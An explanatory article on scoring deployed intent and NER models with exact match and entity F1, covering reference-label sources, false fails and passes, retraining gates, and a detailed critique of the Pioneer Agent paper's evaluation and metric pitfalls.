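# Automatic scoring of deployed models with exact match and entity F1

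## How a deployed model is scored automatically

In automatic scoring, a program grades a model's outputs without a person reading them. Companies use it on small language models that repeat one narrow task, such as sorting customer messages or extracting names from them. The program, or automatic judge, compares each output with a reference label, an answer assumed to be correct, and marks the output right or wrong. A company can then retrain the model on the outputs marked wrong and replace the old version. Two common scores are exact match, for sorting messages, and entity F1, for extracting names.

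### One message, two tasks

Suppose a bank's customer types, "Please move 100 dollars to Ana Silva at Harbor Bank in Lisbon." Before software can act on this message, it must identify what the customer wants. Intent classification does this by assigning the message one purpose from a fixed list, here "transfer" rather than "balance" or "pay bill". *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test set for this task, now known as CLINC150, with 150 intents that range from banking to small talk. The test set also includes queries that fit none of the 150, since real users ask for things that a system cannot do.

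The software also needs the details in the customer's message. Named-entity recognition (NER) finds the names in a text and gives each a type. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder), the report on a contest between NER systems, uses four types: person, organisation, location, and miscellaneous for all other names. Under that scheme, the message contains a person (Ana Silva), an organisation (Harbor Bank) and a location (Lisbon).

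Many assistants do both tasks on every request. *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020), a study of Amazon's Alexa, gives the example "Play a song by Taylor Swift". The intent is to play a song, and "Taylor Swift" fills the artist slot.

### Exact match

A matching rule decides whether a prediction counts as equal to the reference label. For intents the rule can be very simple, because the right answer is one item from a closed list:

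exact match = 1 if the prediction is identical to the reference label, otherwise 0

accuracy = number of outputs that match ÷ number of outputs scored

If the reference label is "transfer", the prediction "transfer" scores 1 and "pay bill" scores 0. A free-text model that answers "transfer money" also scores 0, unless code cleans up the output first.

Accuracy depends a good deal on which messages are scored. Larson and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on their data. It reached 96.9% accuracy on queries that belonged to one of the 150 intents, but recognised only 40.3% of those that belonged to none. Exact-match scoring can detect this weakness only if "out of scope" is one of the reference labels.

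### Entity F1

A message can contain several names, and a model can find some of them, miss others and invent a few. Entity F1 keeps count of all this. In the CoNLL-2003 contest a predicted entity was correct only if it matched an entity in the reference exactly, which means the same words and the same type. Each such match is a true positive (TP). A predicted entity with no match in the reference is a false positive (FP), and a reference entity that the model did not produce is a false negative (FN). Then:

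precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the entities the model returned that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference entities that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.55.

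Suppose that the model reads the bank message and returns four entities:

| Reference label | Prediction | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva, person | Ana Silva, person | 1 TP |
| Harbor Bank, organisation | Bank, organisation | 1 FP and 1 FN |
| Lisbon, location | Lisbon, location | 1 TP |
| (none) | dollars, miscellaneous | 1 FP |

Precision is 2/4, or 0.5. Recall is 2/3, or 0.667. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.5 × 0.667 ÷ 1.167, or 0.571.

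For a whole test set, CoNLL scoring adds up the counts from every message, then applies the formulas once. *A Finnish News Corpus for Named Entity Recognition* (2019) contrasts this micro-averaging with macro-averaging, which averages the scores for each entity type, so that a rare type weighs as much as a common one. A reported "F1" can refer to either average.

*A Survey on Recent Advances in Named Entity Recognition* (Yadav and Bethard, 2019) describes an older, softer scheme that scored the type and the boundaries separately. The answer "Bank", which earns nothing under the CoNLL rule, would earn credit for its type but not for its boundaries under this scheme.

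### From log to deployment

For example, the bank's intent model might label the message about Ana Silva "pay bill". The system acts on that prediction, possibly wrongly, and logs it with the message. Later, the judge retrieves the reference label, "transfer", and adds the verdict "fail" to the record because the two labels differ.

For NER, the team also has to set a cut-off that turns each message's F1, a number between 0 and 1, into a pass or a fail. The strictest cut-off passes a message only if its F1 is 1. The example above, at 0.571, would fail under that cut-off and under many looser ones.

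Failed records go into the failure set, where developers or an automated system look for patterns. If the model repeatedly predicts "pay bill" when the correct label is "transfer", it needs more examples on the border between the two. The failure set can also supply training data directly. The system pairs the customer's message with the reference label instead of the prediction and adds the pair to the next round of training.

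The retrained model must then pass a retraining gate, a numerical condition for replacing the deployed model. The gate usually has two parts, because retraining that fixes one error often introduces another. One part reruns the failure set to see how many failures are gone. The other reruns a regression set, a sample of outputs that passed before, to see whether any now fail. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that uses both scores and by default requires 0.96 on the failure set with at most two regressions. If the new model passes, it replaces the deployed one, and its predictions start to fill the log.

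The gate uses the same judge that filled the failure set, so the judge's errors at the start of the loop will tend to recur at the end.

### Where the reference label comes from

Both scores need a reference label. A company that says it scores outputs "without human labels" can only mean that nobody labels them at the moment of scoring, because a person or a system must already have produced the reference label. The scoring loop can therefore run no faster than those labels arrive. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) distinguishes labels that arrive with the input, labels that arrive after a delay, and labels that never arrive. Live customer messages mostly start out in the last group, and a company has roughly four ways to get labels for them.

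A team can replay a benchmark as traffic by sending messages from a public test set to the deployed model as if customers had written them, then scoring the answers against the published labels. The labels are available from the start and cost the team nothing because others have paid for them, but producing them can take considerable money and labor. Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers $0.20 for each writing task, but when they asked for queries outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the queries they received qualified, and sorting them required people who knew all the intents well. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's entity labels were annotated by hand at the University of Antwerp. Benchmark labels also contain mistakes, and the scores measure only how the model does on the benchmark's messages, which may look little like those of the bank's own customers.

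Human labels arrive later, after people read a sample of the log and write down the right answers. This is the most direct source of labels and usually the slowest. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model update at Airbnb took three months when people annotated offline, in spreadsheets and a labelling tool. The cycle shrank to weeks when 40 support agents annotated during their normal work, at about 11 cases each per day. They were judging suggested replies and source documents, not intents, but 40 people labelling intents at the same rate would also produce about 440 labelled cases a day.

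In other fields, the company can't control how long labels take to arrive. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period", which lasts from days to months in fraud detection and credit scoring. Some labels arrive only for cases the model selected. For example, a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if the system approved the loan, so wrong refusals are never counted as errors (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026).

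**A larger, more expensive model** can answer the same messages, and its answers become the reference labels. These labels are available immediately, but producing them requires running the larger model. NVIDIA's *Build Efficient AI Agents Through Model Distillation* describes a full loop that works this way. A large model handles the live traffic, and the system logs its responses, removes duplicates and splits the rest into data for training and testing small models. The logged responses are the only reference. In NVIDIA's demonstration, which used synthetic queries instead of customer messages, a model with 1 billion parameters reached 98% of the accuracy of one with 70 billion at choosing which software tool to call. NVIDIA's *Build Continuous Refining AI Agents with Data Flywheels* says the company has since deprecated the blueprint, though the design does not depend on its software.

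*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a related method that hospitals have tried. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and the hospital uses these diagnoses in place of true labels to check its image-reading AI. According to the review, these surrogate labels introduce their own errors.

Customers who get the wrong response tend to interrupt, give up or rephrase the request. Park and colleagues used this behaviour to create reference labels for Alexa. They took the interpretation of the rephrased request as the right answer for the original if the user seemed dissatisfied at first and content after rephrasing. The method needs no annotators, and the data can come in weekly. But it relies on two detectors, one for dissatisfaction and one for rephrasing, whose F1 scores were only somewhat above 0.70. The training also used more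 than 8 million pairs of requests, which few companies could collect.

Expert annotators compared 1,000 of the resulting labels with Alexa's original interpretations and judged the new label better in 399 cases and worse in 77. In most of the rest, the two were about equally good or bad. Quality varied by subject. In a sample of 100 requests to control a device, the new label was worse in 14 cases and better in 9. Results from open-ended chat are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed success in using complaints from real conversations to improve a model.

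### False fails and false passes

A false fail is a correct output that the judge marks wrong, and a false pass is a wrong output that the judge marks right.

Exact match only compares two strings, so the causes of false fails and false passes are easy to identify. A false fail occurs when the reference label is wrong or is only one of several valid answers. A false pass occurs when the model gives the same wrong answer as the reference. This would be a coincidence with human labels, but it is much more likely with model-written references, because the small model has trained on the larger model's answers and the judge then tests it against more of them. The small model will learn any mistake that the larger model makes consistently, and the judge will pass it.

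User behaviour has the opposite weakness, since relying on it can produce false fails. Annotators working with Park and colleagues examined 1,000 requests after which users had seemed dissatisfied, and traced the dissatisfaction to a wrong interpretation in only 14.3% of them. In another 24.8%, the interpretation was correct and the response was poor for some other reason. A judge that treated all dissatisfaction as evidence of a misread request would wrongly fail the model on all of these. The researchers trained a second model to filter the cases, which raised the share of real interpretation errors to 39.0%.

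False fails also matter more as a model improves, because they make up a larger share of the failure set. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 messages correctly and the judge wrongly fails 20 of those correct answers. The failure set then has 70 entries, and 29% of them are false fails. If the model improves to 990 correct answers and the judge's error rate stays the same, the set shrinks to about 30 entries, and two thirds of them are false fails.

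These errors distort three decisions, the first of which is whether to retrain. False fails lower the score and can trigger unnecessary retraining, while false passes hide a real decline. Late labels also hide a decline, at least for a while. In the simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm for falling precision went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never went off when labels took as long as mental-health outcomes usually take. Monitoring the incoming messages instead helps only partly. Solozobov tested this approach on about 590,000 payment transactions and caught every simulated shift in the inputs, but missed cases where the inputs looked the same and the right answers had changed.

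Scoring errors also affect the choice of training data. When a wrong reference label causes a false fail, that label enters the training data as a correction. Atreja and colleagues found a question about today's weather in CLINC150 labeled with the intent for how long a replacement bank card takes, and a model trained on this pair learns the wrong intent. A false pass is missing from the failure set, so the error goes uncorrected, and it can also become training data. When Park and colleagues retrained part of Alexa on more than 10 million requests, they relabeled about 300,000 and kept the existing interpretation as the correct answer wherever they had detected no dissatisfaction, so misreadings that users put up with were used as correct answers in training.

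The last decision is whether to release the new model, and a wrong reference label can reverse it. Suppose the old model gave a wrong answer, the reference label contained the same mistake, and the record ended up in the regression set. If the new model answers correctly, it is scored as a regression. Under a limit of two regressions, three such records are enough to block a better model. Wrong labels in the failure set also favor the wrong candidate, because a model can pass those records only by reproducing the mistake.

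### Fixed rules and language models as judges

Exact match and entity F1 take little compute. The same code always assigns the same score to a given output and reference, but different programs may score them differently. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025), a thesis on evaluating NER, lists undocumented behaviour of scoring programs among the reasons published results are hard to reproduce.

The main alternative is to give a large language model the message and the output, with or without a reference label, and have it grade the output. An LLM judge can treat "transfer money" as equivalent to "transfer", and it can grade summaries or replies, for which exact comparison is nearly useless. But its errors can't be traced to a label or a written rule. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that these judges favour answers in a certain position, longer answers, and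 their own answers.

Some LLM judges are much more likely to pass a wrong answer than to fail a correct one. One judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), which checked answers for required elements, accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Programs can make the opposite error. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used executable programs to grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. On two test collections, the programs gave the lowest grade to more than a quarter of the passages that human assessors had given the highest. The share fell below 9% when some labelled examples were available. The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and neither is intent classification or NER.

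Taking a vote among several language models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

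## A documented retraining loop that runs on both scores

Pioneer Agent is a program that retrains small language models on their own logged mistakes. Atreja and colleagues described it in April 2026 and tested it on one intent model, scored by exact match, and one NER model, scored by entity F1. All eight authors list Fastino Labs as their affiliation, and Fastino sells a product, Pioneer, built on this system. In both tests, the agent retrained GLiNER2, a small model developed by Fastino that can classify messages and extract names. The company had a commercial interest in good results, but the paper contains enough numbers to check several of its claims.

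A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the loop. It searches the log, writes training examples, starts training runs and decides when to stop.

### From logged record to training data

Each record in the log has six fields: the message, the deployed model's output, a corrected output, a pass or fail verdict, the reason for the verdict, and details of the judge, such as its criteria. If the judge is a scoring rule, the corrected output is the reference label and the reason is the score breakdown. A person can override the verdict.

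The agent groups the failures by pattern and marks each group as fixable or external. External failures have causes that retraining can't remove, such as a badly written prompt or a message with no clear meaning. For each fixable group, the agent writes new messages that should trigger the same mistake and runs the deployed model on them. If the model seems to confuse two intents, for instance, the agent writes messages that could fit either one.

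This last step gives some protection against false fails. If a wrong reference label puts a record into the failure set, the deployed model will probably still handle similar new messages correctly, which suggests that there was no real weakness. The protection is incomplete because the agent writes the new messages and so presumably also writes their reference answers. Messages that the deployed model gets wrong go into the training data, so even a log with human labels can lead to training examples with model-written references.

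The training data has up to three parts. Corrected failures make up 40–60% of it. Another 25–35% are "hard negatives", messages that resemble a failure but have a different right answer, which teach the model to distinguish similar intents. The last 10–20% is a sample of the deployed model's earlier training data, which keeps the model from forgetting what it learned. If the deployed model had no earlier training on the task, corrected failures take this share instead. Training always restarts from the original base model, so a team can undo a bad round by returning to the previous dataset.

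For classification and NER, the agent usually aims for only 100 to 200 examples, so a single wrong reference label can affect as much as 1% of the training data. The wrong label can also lead to a second bad example, because the agent is supposed to pair every difficult case with a hard negative. When a human makes a correction, another part of the system finds similar unlabelled messages and applies the correction to them, so a mistaken correction would also spread.

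### The two conditions of the gate

Atreja and colleagues set the gate's limit at a fixed two regressions because a percentage would allow more of them on a larger regression set. They define the gate as accepting a model with two regressions, but they describe a training procedure that rejects a model with two or more.

The other condition, a score of 0.96 on the failure set, is a default. The agent, which also does the retraining, may lower it after concluding that training can't fix the remaining failures. A model that reaches the threshold must also pass a test on the previous round's evaluation set, again with at most two regressions.

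If the model falls short, the agent's next step depends on the score. Below 0.80, it rebuilds the dataset. Between 0.80 and 0.95, it keeps the data and changes the training settings. Above 0.95, it adds two or three examples for each remaining pattern of failure. If a new version scores lower than the previous version, the agent goes back to the previous version.

### The intent model

For the first case study, GLiNER2 sorted 2,999 messages from CLINC150 into 30 intents. Under exact match, 2,546 outputs passed and 453 failed. The agent found that a few specific confusions caused many of the failures:

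| Correct intent | Model's answer | Failures with this answer |
|---|---|---|
| flight status | time | 39 of 40 |
| change user name | what can I ask you | 39 of 58 |
| change language | translate | 25 |
| translate | change language | 25 |
| replacement card duration | time | 23 of 26 |
| rollover 401k | transfer | 23 of 26 |
| maybe | fun fact | 17 of 29 |

These seven confusions account for 191 of the 453 failures, or 42%. Some have an obvious cause. Questions about a flight's status and about a replacement bank card both tend to start with "how long", and the model classified them as questions about the time. Others come from the label list. CLINC150 labels "I have no clue" with the intent "maybe", which a model could hardly predict without examples.

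The agent built a training set of 1,254 examples, far more than its usual 100 to 200, from corrected failures and hard negatives for each confused pair. It trained one candidate by updating all of the model's weights and another with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. The agent chose the fully updated candidate, which correctly answered 450 of the 453 examples that had failed and still passed 197 of the 198 that had passed before. Atreja and colleagues estimate that the whole run, including a second attempt, cost $3.48.

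Three failures remained. One was a request for time off phrased as a general question. Another was ambiguous between two overlapping intents, "what can I ask you" and "definition". The third was the mislabelled question about today's weather, which the agent recognised as an error in the benchmark.

The agent then added 17 examples to fix the other two failures and retrained. The score on the failure set fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, meaning that about seven messages failed instead of three, and the agent returned to the first version. Atreja and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between the new examples and what the model had already learned. That may be right, but they report only one training run for each version, and two runs on the same data can easily differ by four messages. The rollback was sensible either way, since the new version offered no gain.

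The agent examined the weather question because the model still failed it after retraining. Had the model learned to give the wrong label, the judge would have counted the record as fixed, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it. Other messages among the 450 could also be mislabelled. The paper also gives an adjusted score of 99.6%, which leaves out the weather question. This adjustment can only raise the score, because it removes a label error that counted against the model and keeps any that counted in its favour.

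### What 99.3% measures

Atreja and colleagues summarise the case as an improvement from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures cover different messages. The 84.9% is the pass rate on the whole log, and the 99.3% is the share of the failure set that the new model got right, where the old model scored zero by definition.

| Messages | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Failure set (453) | 0 | 450 (99.3%) |
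| Sample of earlier passes (198) | 198 | 197 (99.5%) |
| Whole log (2,999) | 2,546 (84.9%) | about 2,983 (99.5%), estimated |

The estimate in the last row assumes that the new model keeps earlier passes at the rate seen in the sample. It is almost the same as the headline figure, so the mismatch makes little numerical difference here. The difference could have been large if the new model had broken more earlier passes.

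The overlap between training and test data is a bigger problem. By design, the failure set serves as the test set, and corrected versions of the same failures form the first part of the training data. Atreja and colleagues don't say how many of the 453 failures were among the 1,254 training examples, but all of them could have been included. A model can get a high score by memorising the answers. The score therefore shows that training taught the model to reproduce the labels it was given, but not how often it would be right about a new customer's message.

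The 198 earlier passes don't fill this gap. Atreja and colleagues describe the regression set as held out from training, but it contains only messages that the old model had answered correctly. New traffic would also include the kind of message that the old model got wrong.

A clean test was available. Larson and colleagues collected 150 queries for each intent, with 100 for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Thirty intents therefore have 4,500 labelled queries, about 1,500 more than the log contained. The log's size suggests that it was the training portion, which would be 3,000 queries. If so, all 900 test queries were still unused, but Atreja and colleagues report no score on them.

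They also don't compare the agent with ordinary training on the same labels. The old model in this case was the GLiNER2 base model, which had never trained on these intents, so almost any competent training would have raised its score. BERT scored 96.9% on all 150 intents after training on only 100 queries per intent, and Larson and colleagues tested it on queries from crowd workers who had written none of the training data. Choosing among 30 intents should be easier, so a team could probably have reached the high nineties by training on all 2,999 labelled messages, without any failure analysis.

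The company's marketing omits these qualifications. Fastino Labs lists "99.3% accuracy on intent classification (CLINC150)" among the product's results, which a reader would take to mean accuracy on the benchmark's own 150-intent test. A Pioneer blog post repeats the rise from 84.9% to 99.3% without mentioning the failure set.

### What a sample of 198 can detect

The regression set's power to catch damage depends on its size, and the calculation is short. Suppose that retraining breaks a share *p* of all the earlier passes, and that the regression set is a random sample of 198. The probability of at most two regressions is:

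P(pass) = (1 − p)^198 + 198 × p × (1 − p)^197 + 19,503 × p² × (1 − p)^196

The terms are the probabilities of zero, one and two regressions, and 19,503 is the number of ways to pick two messages out of 198. If retraining breaks 2% of the earlier passes, the terms are 0.018, 0.074 and 0.149. They add up to 0.241, so this model would get through the regression half of the gate about 24% of the time. The same calculation for other rates gives:

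| Share of earlier passes broken | Number broken, out of 2,546 | Chance of passing if two regressions are allowed | Chance of passing if only one is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13 | 92% | 74% |
| 1% | 25 | 68% | 41% |
| 2% | 51 | 24% | 9% |
| 3% | 76 | 6% | 2% |

The last two columns correspond to the paper's two versions of the rule. The difference matters most for a model that does moderate damage.

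The actual result was one regression in 198, or 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to about 2.8%, because at that rate a sample of 198 would show one regression or none about 2.5% of the time. So the result is compatible with about 70 broken messages among the 2,546. Even then, the new model would get far more of the log right than the old one. But a company might care more about 70 new errors than about 450 old ones, for example if its staff had learned to work around the old ones.

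The gate also gets stricter as the regression set grows, because the limit stays at two regressions. Atreja and colleagues set the size of this set at 30–100% of the failure set, which here means 136 to 453 messages. A model that breaks 2% of earlier passes has a 49% chance of passing with 136 messages and a less than 1% chance with 453, so the choice of size can determine whether a model is deployed.

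Rerunning all 2,546 earlier passes would remove the sampling error for the logged messages, and it would take little compute with a model as small as GLiNER2. However, a limit of two regressions would then be far too strict, because at the observed rate of 0.5% the new model would have about 13 and fail. A percentage limit would work better for the larger set, along with a separate check of any intent with several regressions.

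The sample is especially weak at detecting damage to a single intent. Atreja and colleagues sample across labels, and an even spread over 30 intents gives six or seven messages for each. The gate would catch retraining that broke every message of one intent, but if retraining broke only a third of them and damaged nothing else, the model would pass more often than not.

Repeated attempts weaken the gate further, because the agent trains several candidates and can keep going until one passes. If three candidates each broke 2% of earlier passes and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the gate would be 56%. Real candidates share most of their training data and tend to fail on the same messages, so the true chance should be between 24%, the figure for a single candidate, and 56%.

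### The NER model

The second case study used 3,020 texts from CoNLL-2003. Before retraining, GLiNER2 had an entity F1 of only 0.345 on them, and only 280 texts (9.3%) passed. Atreja and colleagues do not give the F1 a text had to reach to pass, so the pass rate is hard to interpret. If a model found three of the four names in every text, every text would fail under a strict cut-off but could pass under a looser one.

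The error counts are more informative. There were 11,367 false positives and 1,890 false negatives, about six to one. The paper doesn't give the number of true positives, but it follows from the formula for F1, which can also be written as 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN). Solving for TP gives:

TP = F1 × (FP + FN) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1)) = 0.345 × 13,257 ÷ 1.31 ≈ 3,491

precision ≈ 3,491 ÷ (3,491 + 11,367) ≈ 0.235

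recall ≈ 3,491 ÷ (3,491 + 1,890) ≈ 0.65

The model found about two thirds of the names and returned more than three wrong entities for each correct one. This derivation assumes that F1 was calculated from counts added up over all texts, as in the published evaluation code for GLiNER, the predecessor of GLiNER2, which also requires exact boundaries and types. The result is plausible for the data because it implies 1.8 names per text, close to the 1.5 to 1.7 names per sentence in the English files that Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder prepared.

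The agent identified two sources of false positives. The model often returned entities from texts that contained none, and it often gave the same words several types at once. For example, if it labels "Lisbon" as both a location and an organisation, the organisation label is a false positive. The agent therefore built its training data around texts without names and around phrases that only look like names. A team that looked only at F1 might well have added more examples of names, which would have done little to reduce the false positives.

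The agent also replaced the base version of GLiNER2 with a larger one and raised the threshold for returning an entity. The model gives each possible entity a probability and by default returns those above 0.5. After trying several values, the agent settled on 0.99. Entity F1 rose to 0.810, and the number of failing texts fell from 2,740 to 821.

Atreja and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed, and raising the threshold requires no retraining. A higher threshold can remove wrong entities but can't find missing ones. At best, it would have removed all 11,367 false positives and kept all 3,491 true positives, giving a precision of 1, a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.787. Since the final F1 was 0.810, the larger model or the new training data must have helped find some names that the old model missed. Still, the threshold could in principle account for most of the gain. Running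 the old model at a threshold of 0.99 would have shown how much it contributed.

The final score also has the same weakness as in the intent case, since the failing texts supplied both the training data and the test. The agent seems to have picked the threshold and model size on those texts too, as the paper describes no separate set for this. A score of 0.810 is also not high for CoNLL-2003. The best system in the original 2003 contest reached 0.888 on the English test set, which it had not trained on. Pioneer suggests in its customer guide that an F1 above 0.85 generally means a model is ready for production.

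The gate would have rejected this model under its default rules. The model fixed 70% of the failure set, well below the 96% threshold, so the agent must have lowered the threshold if it accepted the model. Atreja and colleagues don't report the number of regressions for this case. They also could not have built a regression set by their own rule, which would have required 822 passing texts (30% of the 2,740 failures) when only 280 had passed. A gate of this kind has few correct results to protect when the deployed model is mostly wrong, which is also when retraining is most attractive.

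### Where the verdicts came from

Both case studies replayed a public benchmark, with its human labels, through Fastino's platform. Atreja and colleagues call them "production-style" deployments, and elsewhere in the paper "real" ones, but neither used messages from a company's customers. The CoNLL-2003 texts are news stories. The two cases show that the loop can run on exact match and entity F1 when each output has a reference label from the start, which is the easiest situation for a team. The paper's main results come from AdaptFT-Bench, a set of artificially corrupted logs, and concern other tasks.

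The paper also gives two accounts of the judge. The case studies say the verdicts come from exact match and entity F1, while the benchmark description and an appendix say they come from a language model, with human corrections where available. The two judges would make different mistakes, so a reader needs to know which one produced the 453 failures. The weather question suggests it was exact match, because a language model would probably have accepted a sensible answer, while exact match rejects anything other than the benchmark's absurd label. The error counts in the NER case also look like the output of a scoring rule.

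For live traffic, the commercial product has to find its training examples differently. According to Pioneer's documentation page *Adaptive Inference*, it looks for messages that the model was unsure about or that are otherwise informative, and adds any corrections users submit. The company describes those corrections as its best signal. According to an earlier version of the page, a retrained model that scored better went into use automatically. According to the current version, customers control the release, though the page's summary still describes promotion as automatic.

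The product tests a new model on held-out data before release, and a separate Pioneer guide explains how customers can run such a test on their own labelled dataset. Held-out data provides a better test than the failure set because the model has not trained on the answers.

Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that looking for uncertain outputs also makes people less likely to review systematic mistakes, because models tend to be overconfident about them. The flight-status messages could be an example, since the model called 39 of them questions about the time and may have been quite sure of each one. They propose lowering the model's confidence for labels it has often got wrong, which requires a record of past errors and therefore some correct answers to compare with.

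## What the two formulas count and what they ignore

Exact match and entity F1 can mislead a company even when it has a correct reference label for every message. Both reduce an output to a few counts that leave out how far off a wrong answer was and how much harm it did. The scores also depend on which messages the team includes, how it averages the results, and details of the scoring program that the formulas don't specify.

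### Why a near miss costs more than an omission

Consider a set of messages that contains ten names. One model finds eight of them exactly and omits two. Another model finds the same eight and also returns the remaining two with slightly wrong boundaries, such as "Bank" for "Harbor Bank". With F1 written as 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), the scores are:

two names omitted: 16 ÷ (16 + 0 + 2) = 0.89

two names with wrong boundaries: 16 ÷ (16 + 2 + 2) = 0.80

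The model that returned more information gets the lower score, because each near miss counts as both a false positive and a false negative, while an omission counts only as a false negative.

Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, a blog post, drew attention to this double penalty and measured it on his own NER system. He sorted the system's output on the CoNLL-2003 development data into kinds of events:

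| Event | Number | False positives and negatives per event |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entity | 4,792 | 0 |
| Missed entity | 118 | 1 |
| False alarm | 120 | 1 |
| Wrong type | 472 | at least 2 |
| Wrong boundaries | 102 | at least 2 |
| Wrong type and boundaries | 75 | at least 2 |

The last three rows make up 649 of the 887 errors, or 73%. If each of them added exactly two to the combined count of false positives and false negatives, the system's F1 was 0.862. If the system had returned nothing in those places, its F1 would have been about 0.915. Some errors add more than two. For example, a system that splits the company name "Smith and Newcomb and Co." into two people and a company produces three false positives and a false negative.

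Of course, no system can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. But it can estimate how likely each one is to be right, and the formula implies a cut-off. The denominator of F1 is the number of entities returned plus the number in the reference. Returning one more entity therefore always adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the entity is exactly right. If *p* is the probability of that, then on a large test set:

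returning the entity raises the expected F1 only if *p* > F1 ÷ 2

At an F1 of 0.86, the cut-off is 43%. Suppose a model assigns a probability of nearly 100% to a name being present, split equally between three possible boundaries. Each has a probability of about 33%, so returning nothing gives a higher expected F1. With two equally likely boundaries, each has a probability of about 50%, so the model should return one, or both if the software allows overlapping entities. Manning's warning that F1 encourages systems to leave out uncertain entities is therefore right, but only for entities whose probability of being correct is below the cut-off.

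The rule needs honest probabilities. Pioneer Agent's threshold of 0.99 suggests that its NER model's stated probabilities were much higher than its real accuracy.

Changing the balance between precision and recall doesn't remove the problem. F2, a variant of F1 that counts a false negative four times as heavily as a false positive, still scores the model with two omissions higher (0.83) than the model with two wrong boundaries (0.80). Manning notes that any score that rises with both precision and recall has the same problem, including their ordinary average.

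He did not think that this undermined earlier NER research, since a flawed measure can be good enough as long as nobody optimises for it. A retraining loop that keeps the highest-scoring of several candidates comes close to optimising for it, and over several rounds it may select models that leave out difficult names. Esuli and Sebastiani similarly complained in 2010 that tuning extraction systems yields settings that are optimal for "an evaluation measure of dubious standing".

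Manning also argues that in almost any task, people would prefer a near miss to an omission. That claim seems too strong for software that acts on the answer. If a model shortens "Ana Silva" to "Ana", a bank's system might select a different Ana from the customer's contacts. If the name were missing, the system would probably ask who should get the money.

### Partial credit

One response is to give some credit for near misses. Segura-Bedmar, Martínez and Herrero-Zazo (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 9*, computed four versions of F1 for a contest in finding drug names in biomedical texts. Any team can compute the same four with the library nervaluate, which Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023) used in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs* to study how small changes in the input affect NER models. The strict version is the entity F1 of the CoNLL contest. The partial version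 usually gives half a point for an entity whose boundaries overlap the correct ones but don't match them exactly.

Applied to the ten names, the four versions give:

| Version | What has to match | Two omissions | Two wrong boundaries | Two wrong types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Boundaries and type | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exact | Boundaries only | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Partial | Some overlap, any type | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
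| Type | Type, with some overlap | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two models from the start of this section swap ranks under the partial and type versions. Rankings also changed in the contest, where a run from the University of Turku had the highest type score of all 16 runs, 0.777, but came seventh on the strict score.

The four versions are more useful together than alone. The Turku run and one from the University of Lisbon had almost the same strict F1, 0.648 and 0.656, so a team that looked only at strict F1 would have considered them equally good. But the Lisbon run scored 0.781 for boundaries and 0.690 for types, while the Turku run scored 0.666 and 0.777. The Lisbon system mostly needed training examples that distinguish one kind of drug name from another, and the Turku system needed examples that show where a name begins and ends. Computing all four versions takes almost no extra work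 because they use the same outputs and reference labels.

A lenient score has its own weaknesses as a condition for release. Under the type version, a model that returned a whole sentence as a person would get credit for a two-word name inside it. Requiring a minimum overlap prevents this but creates an arbitrary cutoff. In the comments on Manning's post, Hal Daumé recalls that the scoring in ACE, another series of NER evaluations, accepted a match at about 90% of the characters and rejected one just below. He adds that overlap is a poor guide to usefulness. For the name "human interleukin-2 gene", returning only "human" is probably much worse than returning only "gene", but a count of shared characters can't measure that difference.

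Counting each event as one error, as in Manning's table, also has a loophole. Another commenter points out that a system could label an entire sentence as one entity and receive only one error, however many names the sentence contained.

### The same model on different traffic

Entity F1 does not count true negatives. If a message contains no entities and the model returns none, the message adds nothing to the counts of true positives, false positives or false negatives. If the model returns an entity anyway, the message adds a false positive. Messages without entities can therefore lower the score but never raise it, so F1 depends on how many of them the team scores.

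Suppose that the bank's traffic contains 1,000 entities, and the model finds 900 of them and makes no other errors in those messages. In messages without entities, it returns one false entity 5% of the time. The table shows what happens as the number of such messages grows:

| Messages without entities | False positives | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
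| 1,000 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

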